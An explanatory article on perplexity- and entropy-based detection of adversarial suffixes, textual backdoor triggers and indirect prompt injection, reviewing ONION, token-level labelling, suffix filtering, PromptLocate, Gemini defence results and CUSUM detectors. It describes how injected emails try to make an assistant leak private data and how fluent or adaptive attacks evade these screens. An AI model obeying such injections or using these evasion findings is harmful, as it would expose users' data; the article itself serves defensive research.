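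ONION removes each word of a sentence in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure how much the perplexity falls. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles, with five backdoor attacks. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 56 percentage points, while accuracy on clean text fell by about one point. In one experiment on film reviews, ONION found 76% of the trigger words, but only 56% of the words it deleted from the attacked reviews were triggers. From one review, it deleted the trigger "mn" and the ordinary word "screen". It deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews, and most of the deleted words were rare.

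Such deletions do little harm when the task is to decide whether a review is positive, because the other words are usually enough. They would do more harm in a chat system, where the rare word may be the name or part number the user is asking about.

ONION did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, reducing the attack's success rate by only about 38 points on average, from nearly 100%. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence rarely makes the text more fluent, and the remaining words can still activate the backdoor.

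Long texts are also a problem for ONION. It has to score the text again for every word it removes, so the computation grows quickly with length. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed to defend a classifier of full-length film reviews. This is probably in part because perplexity is an average over the whole text, so removing one improbable word barely lowers it when the text is long. A threshold that suits short sentences would then miss the word.

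### Labelling every token in one pass

In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems by scoring the prompt once and then labelling each token as normal or adversarial. They presented the method at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

The method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is normal, its probability is the one the scoring model gives it. If it belongs to an adversarial string, the method assumes that every printable token was equally likely. A real search for a suffix doesn't pick tokens this way, but its distribution is too complicated to write down, so the method uses a uniform one for simplicity.

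Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into costs. A normal label costs the token's surprisal, s(xᵢ), and an adversarial label costs ln M, where M is the number of printable tokens. Choosing the cheaper label for each token separately works badly, because ordinary text contains isolated rare tokens and suffixes contain some common ones. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty λ for each change of label between neighbouring tokens. With cᵢ = 0 for a normal token and cᵢ = 1 for an adversarial one, the method finds the labels that minimise

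Σ [(1 − cᵢ) s(xᵢ) + cᵢ (ln M + μ)] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers all neighbouring pairs. The constant μ raises or lowers the amount that every adversarial label adds to the total. The penalty comes from the fused lasso, a statistical method that favours equal neighbouring values.

At λ = 0, the method judges each token alone. If λ is extremely large, it gives the whole prompt one label, which depends only on the overall perplexity, as in a plain perplexity filter. Values in between favour unbroken spans but don't fix their length in advance, whereas a window does.

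Because the first token has no context, Hu and colleagues set its two costs equal, so it takes the label of the second token.

### A worked example

Suppose six tokens have surprisals of 2, 3, 11, 4, 12 and 10. Each adversarial label adds 7 to the total, including μ, and each switch between labels adds 2. For simplicity, we treat the first token like the others. In the table, N means normal and A means adversarial.

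| Labels | Cost of the tokens | Cost of the switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N N A A A A | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| N N A N A A | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| N N N N A A | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| N N N N N N | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| A A A A A A | 42 | 0 | 42 |

Judging each token alone gives the labels in the second row, because only the third, fifth and sixth tokens have surprisals above 7. The fourth token has an unremarkable surprisal of 4. Labelling it adversarial adds 3 to the objective but removes two switches, which subtracts 4. The penalty therefore puts this token in the adversarial span, and the first row has the lowest objective value of all possible labellings. With a penalty below 1.5 per switch, the fourth token would stay normal.

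Six tokens have only 64 possible labellings, but 100 tokens have about 10³⁰, far too many to check. Dynamic programming finds the labelling with the lowest objective value by working from left to right. At each token, it keeps only the best labelling so far that ends in a normal label and the best that ends in an adversarial label.

| Token | Surprisal | Cheapest ending in normal | Cheapest ending in adversarial |
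|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 35 |

For example, the lowest total for a labelling that ends with an adversarial third token is 14, which is 5 for the two normal tokens, 2 for the switch and 7 for the label. At the end, the program picks the smaller total, 35, and traces back the choices that led to it.

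If the text had stopped after the fourth token, the method would have labelled that token normal, since 20 is less than 21, but the improbable tokens after it change the label. A system that labels tokens as the user types would therefore have to revise some labels later. The computation grows linearly with the length of the prompt, and the scoring model runs only once.

### A probability for each token

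The cheapest labelling gives no indication of how close the alternatives were. Hu and colleagues' other version gives every possible labelling a probability that falls exponentially with its total cost:

P(labels | tokens) = exp(−total cost) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−total cost) over all labellings, so the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is called a linear-chain graphical model because each label depends directly only on its own token and the neighbouring labels. A token's probability of being adversarial is the sum of the probabilities of all labellings that mark it as adversarial. A forward and a backward pass over the tokens compute this sum without listing the labellings.

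In the example, the labelling with the lowest objective value has a probability of about 56%, and the two with a value of 36 have about 20% each. The six tokens have probabilities of 0.2%, 1.5%, 78%, 58%, 99.6% and 99.2% of being adversarial. The fourth token is a close call, which the labels alone don't show. An operator could, for instance, remove only tokens above 90% and have a person check the doubtful ones.

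The same calculation also scores the whole prompt by giving the probability that at least one token is adversarial, which is 99.95% in the example. For one real suffix attack, Hu and colleagues calculated a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ that the prompt contained no adversarial tokens.

Such extreme figures aren't real error rates, because the model assumes that every token comes either from text that GPT-2 predicts well or from a uniform random draw. It would give the same near-certain probability of an attack to ordinary text that GPT-2 predicts worse than a random draw, perhaps a corrupted log file.

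### How strict the default settings are

Hu and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with λ = 20 and μ = −1. If GPT-2 had 50,000 printable tokens, labelling a token adversarial would carry a penalty of about 9.8 nats. Labelling a single odd token in the middle of a prompt would also require two switches, which add 40 nats. The token would therefore be labelled adversarial on its own only if its surprisal exceeded 49.8 nats, a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Surnames and typing errors are unlikely to be that improbable.

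A suffix requires only one switch. Five tokens with a surprisal of 14 each would be enough, since each token's surprisal exceeds the label's penalty by about 4.2. A similar string in the middle of a prompt requires two switches, so it would have to be about twice as long.

The average surprisal of the span must also exceed 9.8 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 18,000. A garbled stretch with a perplexity of 10,000 would count as normal, however long it was. The high threshold makes false alarms less likely but limits the method to text that the scoring model predicts very badly. An operator can lower μ to catch milder cases, at the risk of more false alarms.

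### Results on suffix attacks

The test data were 107 harmful requests with suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search, and 107 plain requests without suffixes. Both versions of the method classified every prompt correctly with the smallest GPT-2 and with seven larger models, up to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The smallest model runs on an ordinary processor and needs less than a gigabyte of memory.

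The token labels were nearly as good. The next table gives precision and recall for tokens instead of prompts. Its figures are for the version that finds the labelling that minimizes the objective function, and the probabilistic version's are almost the same.

| Scoring model | Settings | Token precision | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Default | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Tuned | 99% | 96% |
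| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Tuned | 99.9% | 99.8% |

At the default settings, the predicted span would cover almost all of a 20-token suffix, plus two or three tokens of the request. The tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose λ and μ to maximise the overlap between the true and predicted spans, and they describe only one collection of prompts for both tuning and testing.

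The perfect prompt-level result, with no false alarms in 107 prompts, is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3%. The plain prompts were short requests in ordinary English, so the experiment provides little evidence about code, lists of part numbers or other languages, which caused many of the false alarms in the previous section. However, Hu and colleagues show that a sentence containing a citation gets a probability of 0.99996 of being entirely normal.

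The scoring model doesn't have to be neural either. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) use a bigram filter built from counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. It scores windows of eight tokens, with a threshold designed to pass 99.9% of real text.

### Removing the span with a trained model

Once a method has located a suffix, an operator can delete it and let the model answer the rest of the prompt. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) present a system that does this without next-token probabilities. One small model splits the prompt into segments, roughly sentences. Another, a version of the language model BERT that they trained for this task, classifies each segment as part of a suffix or not.

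They trained the classifier on 419,429 machine-generated suffixes attached to ordinary instructions. Some simple rules then correct its output. For example, if a flagged segment stands alone between two unflagged ones, the system removes the flag, because a real suffix rarely appears in the middle of normal text. This smoothing has a similar purpose to Hu and colleagues' switch penalty, but by default it only removes isolated flags and doesn't fill gaps between flagged segments.

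Khachaturov and Mullins tested the system by trying 20 suffixes for each harmful request, and counted the attack as successful if any suffix worked. They used two generators to produce the suffixes, one older and one newer.

| Model under attack | Suffix generator | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Older | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Newer | 93.1% | 4.0% |
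| GPT-3.5 | Older | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | Newer | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, which doesn't match the 16.9% for GPT-3.5. The system removed 76% of the suffixes completely. In one failure, two ordinary-looking words from the suffix remained, and GPT-3.5 still complied. In 2.9% of cases the system deleted the entire prompt.

The classifier's training data came from the same families of suffix generators as the test attacks, so these results don't show how well it would recognise a new kind of suffix. The attacked models are also several generations old. Hu and colleagues' method needs no example attacks, so it should depend less on any one generator, as long as new suffixes are still improbable.

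Deletion leaves the harmful request intact, so it works only if the model refuses that request. Khachaturov and Mullins excluded Vicuna from their tests because it complied with more than half of the requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing failed to protect Alpaca for the same reason.

They also measured how the filter changed three models' accuracy on ordinary benchmark tasks. They didn't run the last three tasks on GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's interface limits access to the probabilities those tasks require.

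| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | −1.5% | −0.5% | +0.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | −0.6% | +0.8% | −1.0% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | −0.3% | −0.2% | – |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | −3.0% | −3.4% | – |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference (WinoGrande) | −3.9% | −5.1% | – |

Khachaturov and Mullins call these effects minimal, which is fair for the first three tasks but generous for the last two. WinoGrande questions have two answers, so a model given a damaged question can still guess correctly half the time. A drop of 5% therefore suggests that the filter damaged considerably more than 5% of the questions. The tasks are also mostly in standard English, and the paper warns that unconventional phrasing could cause more false alarms.

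### What an operator gains from the location

If the operator knows where the strange passage is, they can ask the user about it, remove it, or run a further check on only that part. Asking is safest when the prompt could be genuine, because silently deleting an error code or a line in a foreign language might lead the model to give a fluent answer to the wrong question.

Locating the improbable tokens also makes human review faster. Hu and colleagues colour each token by its probability of being adversarial, so a moderator can see immediately whether the system has flagged gibberish or a chemical name. With only a score for the whole prompt, the moderator would have to search a long document for the cause.

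Finding the exact passage matters most when a prompt combines text from several people. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or a product review. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptLocate* that locating the injected text can show which review it came from and which account posted it. The system can then remove the injected text and finish the original task with the remaining reviews.

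Injected instructions are often perfectly readable, so PromptLocate doesn't look for improbable tokens. It divides the material into segments where the meaning changes and uses a trained detector to find those that contain instructions. The attacker may also have added data for the instructions to work on, which the detector tends to miss. To find this data, PromptLocate uses GPT-2 to compute an inconsistency score:

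ln P(later text | earlier text) − ln P(later text | earlier text and suspect passage)

Both terms also depend on the user's original instruction. A positive score means the suspect passage makes the text after it less probable. A passage of fluent sentences about a different subject could have this effect, so the suspect passage doesn't have to be improbable itself. Jia and colleagues report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight more that they designed to evade the method.

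*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes, but does not yet implement, using the probabilities more directly, by looking for sudden changes in token-by-token perplexity where an injected passage begins. This might work for an abrupt change of style, but a fluent passage could be hard to locate in full. The model's predictions will adapt to the new subject after a few tokens, so the clearest signal may come only at the beginning.

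### Attacks without an improbable span

Hu and colleagues' method relies on attacks having high surprisal and on their improbable tokens being close together. Handwritten jailbreaks usually satisfy neither condition. Since their perplexity resembles that of ordinary text, the method's best labelling would mark every token as normal. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* likewise predicts that perplexity filters will work only on attacks that people can't read.

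Some backdoors have no suspicious words, because the trigger is the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION does poorly against them, since removing a word doesn't produce a telling change in perplexity.

PromptLocate is designed for cases where an attacker controls only part of the prompt. If one person wrote the entire prompt for a single harmful purpose, deleting a passage can't recover a legitimate request, so the operator has to judge the prompt as a whole.

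An automated search can also produce a fluent suffix, whose tokens may have ordinary surprisals. Next-token entropy can help find where the request ends and the suffix begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* reports that 80% of its detector's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

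## Attack text that reads like ordinary language

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* measures how much a perplexity filter's success depends on whether people can read the attack. Google's researchers tested their Gemini model as an assistant with access to a user's emails and calendar. An attacker tried to make Gemini send them the user's private details, such as a passport number, by hiding instructions in an email or calendar invitation.

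### Readable and unreadable injections

The perplexity screen in these tests scores only the retrieved email, because an attacker controls that part and a long conversation would dilute the score. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless emails, then tried three automated attack methods. One produces strings of unrelated tokens, and the other two produce readable text. The table shows the share of each method's attacks that the screen detected with two versions of Gemini 1.5.

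| Injected text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable strings | 75% | 69% |
| Readable text, first method | 0% | 0% |
| Readable text, second method | 0% | 0% |

A 20-token window worked best of the lengths tested, catching about 90% of the unreadable strings at the same false-positive rate. Changing the window length is unlikely to help much with the readable text, which has no marked spike in perplexity.

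Google's warning about false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics is especially relevant to email, since ordinary messages are full of links.

A detection rate of 75% also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker with several strings needs only one that passes and can then send it to many people. If each string independently has a 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 94%.

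The next table shows the effect in tests on Gemini 2.0. It gives the success rate of the best text each method found in a scenario with a calendar invitation. "Adapted" means the attack took the screen into account. The last column gives results without any screen for Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of injections.

| Injected text | Gemini 2.0, no screen | Gemini 2.0, screen | Gemini 2.0, screen, adapted attack | Gemini 2.5, no screen |
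|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable strings | 99% | 98% | 68% | 0% |
| Readable text, first method | 97% | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Readable text, second method | 100% | 99.8% | 62% | 95% |

Two of the three attacks adapted to the screen did worse than those that weren't. Google's researchers suspect that a defended model can remain vulnerable while giving an automated search a poor signal to follow. An attacker can use whichever text works, so the screen offered almost no protection in this scenario.

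The Gemini 2.5 results further weaken the case for a perplexity screen. Training eliminated the unreadable attack in this scenario and reduced its success rate from 75% to 4% in a similar one with emails. The screen therefore works best against the kind of attack that the newer model already resists best. In the most successful defence in the Gemini 2.0 tests, a second model checked whether Gemini's intended action made sense given the user's request, without using the retrieved text. No attack succeeded more than 3% of the time against this defence.

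In Pratap and colleagues' August 2026 audit, all 3,000 records of fluent attacks passed a perplexity filter, but these records came from only 100 prompts, each tested with six models and five thresholds.

### A benchmark with matched perplexity

Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues, of University College London, looked for a signal that still works when perplexity fails. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, they collected 1,012 harmful requests with machine-made suffixes from five families of attack. Most of the suffixes were fluent, but 200 came from an older kind of search that produces gibberish.

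The researchers drew the benign prompts from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of instructions. They measured the perplexity of attacks from three fluent families, sorted the values into 70 ranges, and picked benign prompts so that each range held a similar share of the benign prompts and of the attacks. This gave 1,012 benign prompts with nearly the same distribution of perplexity as the attacks. They repeated the matching for each of six chat models, because each model assigns different probabilities to the same text.

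With the prompts matched, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, depending on the model. This result follows from the matching, so it isn't evidence that perplexity would be equally useless on real traffic. The matching makes the benchmark useful for testing whether another signal adds anything to whole-prompt perplexity.

### Uncertainty before the next token

Their detector uses next-token entropy, the measure of how spread out the model's prediction is. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the entropy is

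H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. This is the surprisal the model expects on average. If 100 tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, the entropy is 4.6 nats, and whichever of them comes next also has a surprisal of 4.6. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, but the second token still has a surprisal of 4.6 if it appears.

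Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that entropy in ordinary requests, including harmful ones, stays close to its level in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions before the user's message. Entropy often rises and stays higher after a machine-made suffix begins, even a fluent one. This is plausibly because a slightly odd word doesn't stand out where the model considers many words possible.

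Entropy is harder to obtain than surprisal because the formula needs the probabilities of all the tokens that could have appeared, so an interface that returns only the probability of each prompt token isn't enough. The detector therefore suits operators who run the model themselves.

### A running sum

The normal level of entropy depends on the model and the system prompt, so the detector estimates it from the system prompt. The baseline μ is the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens. The scale σ is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the baseline. If the median distance is 0.337, the scale is about 0.5. The factor of 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful because a few extreme tokens hardly change them.

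The detector expresses the entropy of each token in the user's message as a distance from the baseline in units of the scale:

Z = (H − μ) / σ

It then keeps a running sum, W, which can't fall below zero:

W(t) = max[0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k]

The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The constant k, called the slack, is zero in the main experiments. The method, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

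Suppose the baseline is 2.0, the scale is 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

| Token | Entropy | Distance from baseline, Z | Running sum, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | – |

The alarm comes at token 5, so the detector doesn't need token 6. The sum was last zero at token 2, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at token 3. A filter that required a single value above 3.5 would have missed the change, because none of these entropies is that high.

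The reset at zero stops a long stretch of predictable text from cancelling a later rise. Without the reset, a request of 50 tokens, each one unit below the baseline, would bring the sum to −50, and the suffix would have to add 50 just to return it to zero.

A running sum is most useful when the change is small but lasts. Suppose a suffix raises entropy by half a unit per token, while individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of one unit. The average over ten tokens is 1.6 standard errors above normal, which happens often by chance. Over 40 tokens it is 3.2, which is rare. A 40-token window would also detect this suffix but would dilute a shorter one, whereas a running sum doesn't require choosing a window length.

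Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster uses a threshold of 43.9 for Llama-2-7B, much higher than the one in the example. A 20-token suffix would have to average 2.2 units above the baseline to reach that threshold from zero, while an 80-token suffix would need to average only about 0.55. The poster's typical curves rise abruptly for gibberish and gradually for fluent suffixes, so the alarm may come late for the fluent ones.

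Long benign prompts could also reach the threshold. With zero slack, the sum doesn't tend to fall when entropy is normal. If the distances from the baseline were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest sum would average a little over 10 in a 100-token prompt and nearly 40 in a 1,000-token one. A positive slack reduces this growth by subtracting a fixed amount at every token.

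Yet a slack of 0.5 lowered the average F1 score on the benchmark from 0.81 to 0.77, and a slack of −0.5 raised it to 0.85. A slack of −0.5 adds half a unit for every token, so longer prompts score higher. This suggests that length may have helped to identify the attacks. The researchers matched the prompts on perplexity but not on length, and an attack prompt contains a suffix as well as a request. An operator whose users paste in long documents should probably not expect the same benefit.

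### Results on six models

F1 combines precision and recall, and gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm. With C attacks caught, M missed and A false alarms,

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A)

Half the prompts in this benchmark are attacks, so a filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity did no better, scoring 0.67 on all six models. The table compares the detector with windowed perplexity, using the window length that worked best for each model.

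| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, entropy sum | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, entropy sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The gain is largest on Llama-2-7B, where whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.46. On Vicuna-7B the two methods tie on F1, and windowed perplexity has the better AUROC. Alshaalan and Rodrigues divided the data into five parts and tested each part with a threshold fitted to the others. On some models, the detector's F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the parts, so its leads of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence. All six models are open-weight, date from 2023 and 2024, and have at most 14 billion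 parameters. Much larger or newer models may behave differently.

Whole-prompt perplexity couldn't separate the prompts in this benchmark at all, because their averages were matched. Windowed perplexity did fairly well, since prompts with the same average perplexity can still differ in their least predictable stretch.

### Whether the gain comes from entropy

The detector replaces surprisal with entropy and windows with a running sum. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the two changes separately on Llama-2-7B, using one-token windows for comparison.

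| Signal | F1, highest single token | F1, running sum | AUROC, highest single token | AUROC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The improvement came from the running sum. Surprisal did better than entropy with either method, and a running sum of surprisals did best. An ordinary perplexity filter therefore already computes the token probabilities needed to detect many of these suffixes, but it misses them because it averages over the whole prompt.

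Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for the rest of their experiments because its baseline can come from the system prompt. That is a practical advantage, but the comparison covers one model, and an operator with a good sample of benign prompts might do better with surprisal, which would also be easier to obtain.

### False alarms

On Llama-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, about 20% of the prompts the detector flagged were benign. Since the benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, this implies the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, only about one flag in 260 would be correct, so an operator would need a much stricter threshold.

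The researchers also tested what happens when benign prompts have higher perplexity than fluent attacks. In a smaller collection with three attack families, they chose benign prompts whose perplexity was about equal to the attacks', then twice as high, then three times as high. They refitted the thresholds each time.

| Benign perplexity relative to attacks | AUROC, entropy sum | Benign prompts flagged, entropy sum | AUROC, windowed perplexity | Benign prompts flagged, windowed perplexity |
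|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.84 | 29% | 0.81 | 37% |
| Twice as high | 0.89 | 20% | 0.73 | 49% |
| Three times as high | 0.90 | 18% | 0.67 | 99% |

The entropy detector caught 83% or 84% of the attacks in every row. In the last row, windowed perplexity was useless at the chosen threshold because it flagged nearly everything. When the researchers made the same change to the main benchmark, windowed perplexity's average F1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

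They left Swahili and Finnish out of the smaller collection to avoid extreme effects of tokenization, so the figures in the table exclude some of the ordinary prompts that might be hardest to score fairly.

### Where the alarms fall

The previous section reported that about 80% of the entropy detector's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. Those figures include false alarms on benign prompts, which have no suffix. Among the attack prompts that each method flagged, the entropy detector's alarms were always inside the suffix, while the share for windowed perplexity was between 31% and 76%, depending on the window length.

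The comparison slightly understates how useful windowed perplexity is, because many of its other alarms came from a window that began just before the suffix and ended inside it. Those alarms would still direct a moderator to roughly the right place. The percentages also describe where the alarm came, not how accurately the suffix's starting point was estimated. A moderator needs that point to remove the suffix, and the estimate will be too early if the sum was already above zero when the suffix began.

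### Fewer calls to a guard model

The detector can also select which prompts to send to a guard model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this with two versions of LLaMA Guard and 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the detector reduced calls to the first version by 22% and to the second by 17%.

At a higher threshold, the savings rose to 42% and 34%, with almost the same F1 as running the guard on everything. The first version needed 7,301 fewer calls, which saved a little over an hour of computing time at about half a second per call. The guard's recall fell from 85% to 82%, so about 20 more of the 724 attacks got through. Its precision rose from 77% to 81% because some benign prompts that it would have wrongly flagged never reached it. F1 barely changed because the drop in false alarms offset the additional missed attacks, but an operator may not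 value the two equally.

Windowed perplexity saved 18% and 14% of the calls under the same rule. The benign prompts in this simulation had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, which favours the entropy detector.

### Attacks the threshold was not fitted to

In the main experiments, the researchers fitted each threshold using attacks from the same five families they tested it on. They also tested each family with a threshold fitted only to the others, and the detector lost its lead over windowed perplexity. Its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many families they included, while windowed perplexity scored between 0.47 and 0.51. With a slack of −0.5, the detector kept a lead of 0.02 or 0.03.

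The drop from about 0.81 probably overstates the decline in detection, because most of it could come from the changed mix of attacks and benign prompts. A test on one family has only 100 to 312 attacks. If all 1,012 benign prompts remain in the test, a detector that still caught 85% of the attacks and flagged 22% of the benign prompts would have an average F1 of only about 0.56. The comparison with windowed perplexity is more informative, although choosing the best window length for each test afterwards somewhat favours windowed perplexity.

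An attacker who knows about the detector is a harder test than an unfamiliar family of attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that such an attacker may try to keep the change in entropy small. Google's results show why testing against a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough. A set of injections that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but a fresh attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 95% of the time in the calendar scenario.

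A running sum also detects an attack only if the individual scores rise. Pratap and colleagues applied CUSUM to whole conversations, adding one harmfulness score per turn. The attacks spread a request over several harmless-looking turns, so the scores hardly rose. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations in which an attack succeeded and in 15% of the others.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their detector for suffixes added to a user's message and left detecting instructions hidden in retrieved documents to future work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes a detector for that case that would combine CUSUM on token-by-token perplexity with a Fourier transform, which measures how rapidly the values go up and down. The proposal assumes that a benign document produces a smooth series, but ordinary text rarely does, since a predictable "of" can come right before an unpredictable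 surname.

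## Unfamiliar conversations and the limits of raw probability

Most of the screens described so far flag text that is harder to predict than normal. Text can also be unusual because it is too easy to predict, and a screen for low probability does not catch such text.

### Why the most probable text isn't typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But that sequence has a probability of only 0.000027. A typical sequence has about ten tails, so anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect that the coin had different odds.

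Any particular run with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such runs, and their combined probability is 13%.

The table gives surprisal in bits, using base-2 logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). Each head has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32 bits.

| Tails in 100 tosses | Average surprisal per toss, in bits | Chance of exactly this many tails |
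|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.63 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.1% |

The coin's entropy, its expected surprisal per toss, is 0.47 bits. Information theorists call the runs whose average surprisal is close to the entropy H the typical set. For a run x of n tosses and a small tolerance ε, the condition is

|−(1/n) log₂ P(x) − H| ≤ ε

As the number of tosses grows, the chance that a run is in the typical set approaches 1, however small the tolerance. The run of 100 heads is well outside the set, but a screen for low probability would rank it as the most normal run.

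A screen for low probability can miss a prompt that is invalid because it repeats text. Suppose a user pastes a ten-token sentence 100 times by mistake. The first copy has a perplexity of 20, and the model gives each later token a probability of 0.99 because it can copy the sentence. The whole prompt has a perplexity of 1.04. The highest ten-token window has a perplexity of only 20, so a windowed screen would miss the error too.

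A two-sided screen would flag prompts whose average surprisal is far above or below normal. The normal level has to be measured on benign prompts rather than taken from the model's own next-token entropy, because entropy also falls when text repeats and so would stay close to surprisal. The screen would also flag some harmless text, such as a standard software licence that the model has nearly memorised. And it would miss a prompt in which very high and very low surprisal average out to a normal level. If half the tokens are repeated text at 0.1 nats each and half are garbled text at 5.9, the average is 3 nats, the same as for ordinary text with a perplexity of 20.

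### Comparing two models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, trace the use of raw probability for detecting unfamiliar data to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that this method could fail completely with images. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like its training data.

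Researchers proposed two remedies in 2019. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether an input was typical rather than whether it was probable. Jie Ren and colleagues divided an input's probability under one model by its probability under a second model that represented general background patterns. Ren later led the study of unfamiliar documents described above.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies such a ratio. If both the familiar and the unfamiliar distributions are known, no other test catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-positive rate. But nobody knows the unfamiliar distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that using raw probability amounts to assuming that it is uniform, as if unfamiliar text were a string of random tokens. In practice, unfamiliar text is usually ordinary language about a different subject.

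They therefore represent unfamiliar text with a pretrained model, which has learned from a very broad collection. The familiar distribution comes from a fine-tuned version, which developers have trained further on text from one domain. The score is

S(x) = P(x under the pretrained model) / P(x under the fine-tuned model)

Its logarithm is the text's total surprisal under the fine-tuned model minus its total surprisal under the pretrained one. A high score means that fine-tuning lowered the text's probability, or raised it less than it did for text from the domain.

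Subtracting one model's total from the other's removes whatever makes the text improbable to both. A random eight-digit account number adds about 18 nats to both totals, so it has almost no effect on the difference. Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a model on its customers' questions and receives two 20-token messages.

| Message | Surprisal, pretrained | Surprisal, fine-tuned | Perplexity, fine-tuned | Logarithm of the ratio |
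|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking question with an account number | 80 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Plainly worded question about cooking | 40 | 45 | 9 | 5 |

Perplexity makes the banking question look less familiar, and the ratio correctly picks out the cooking question.

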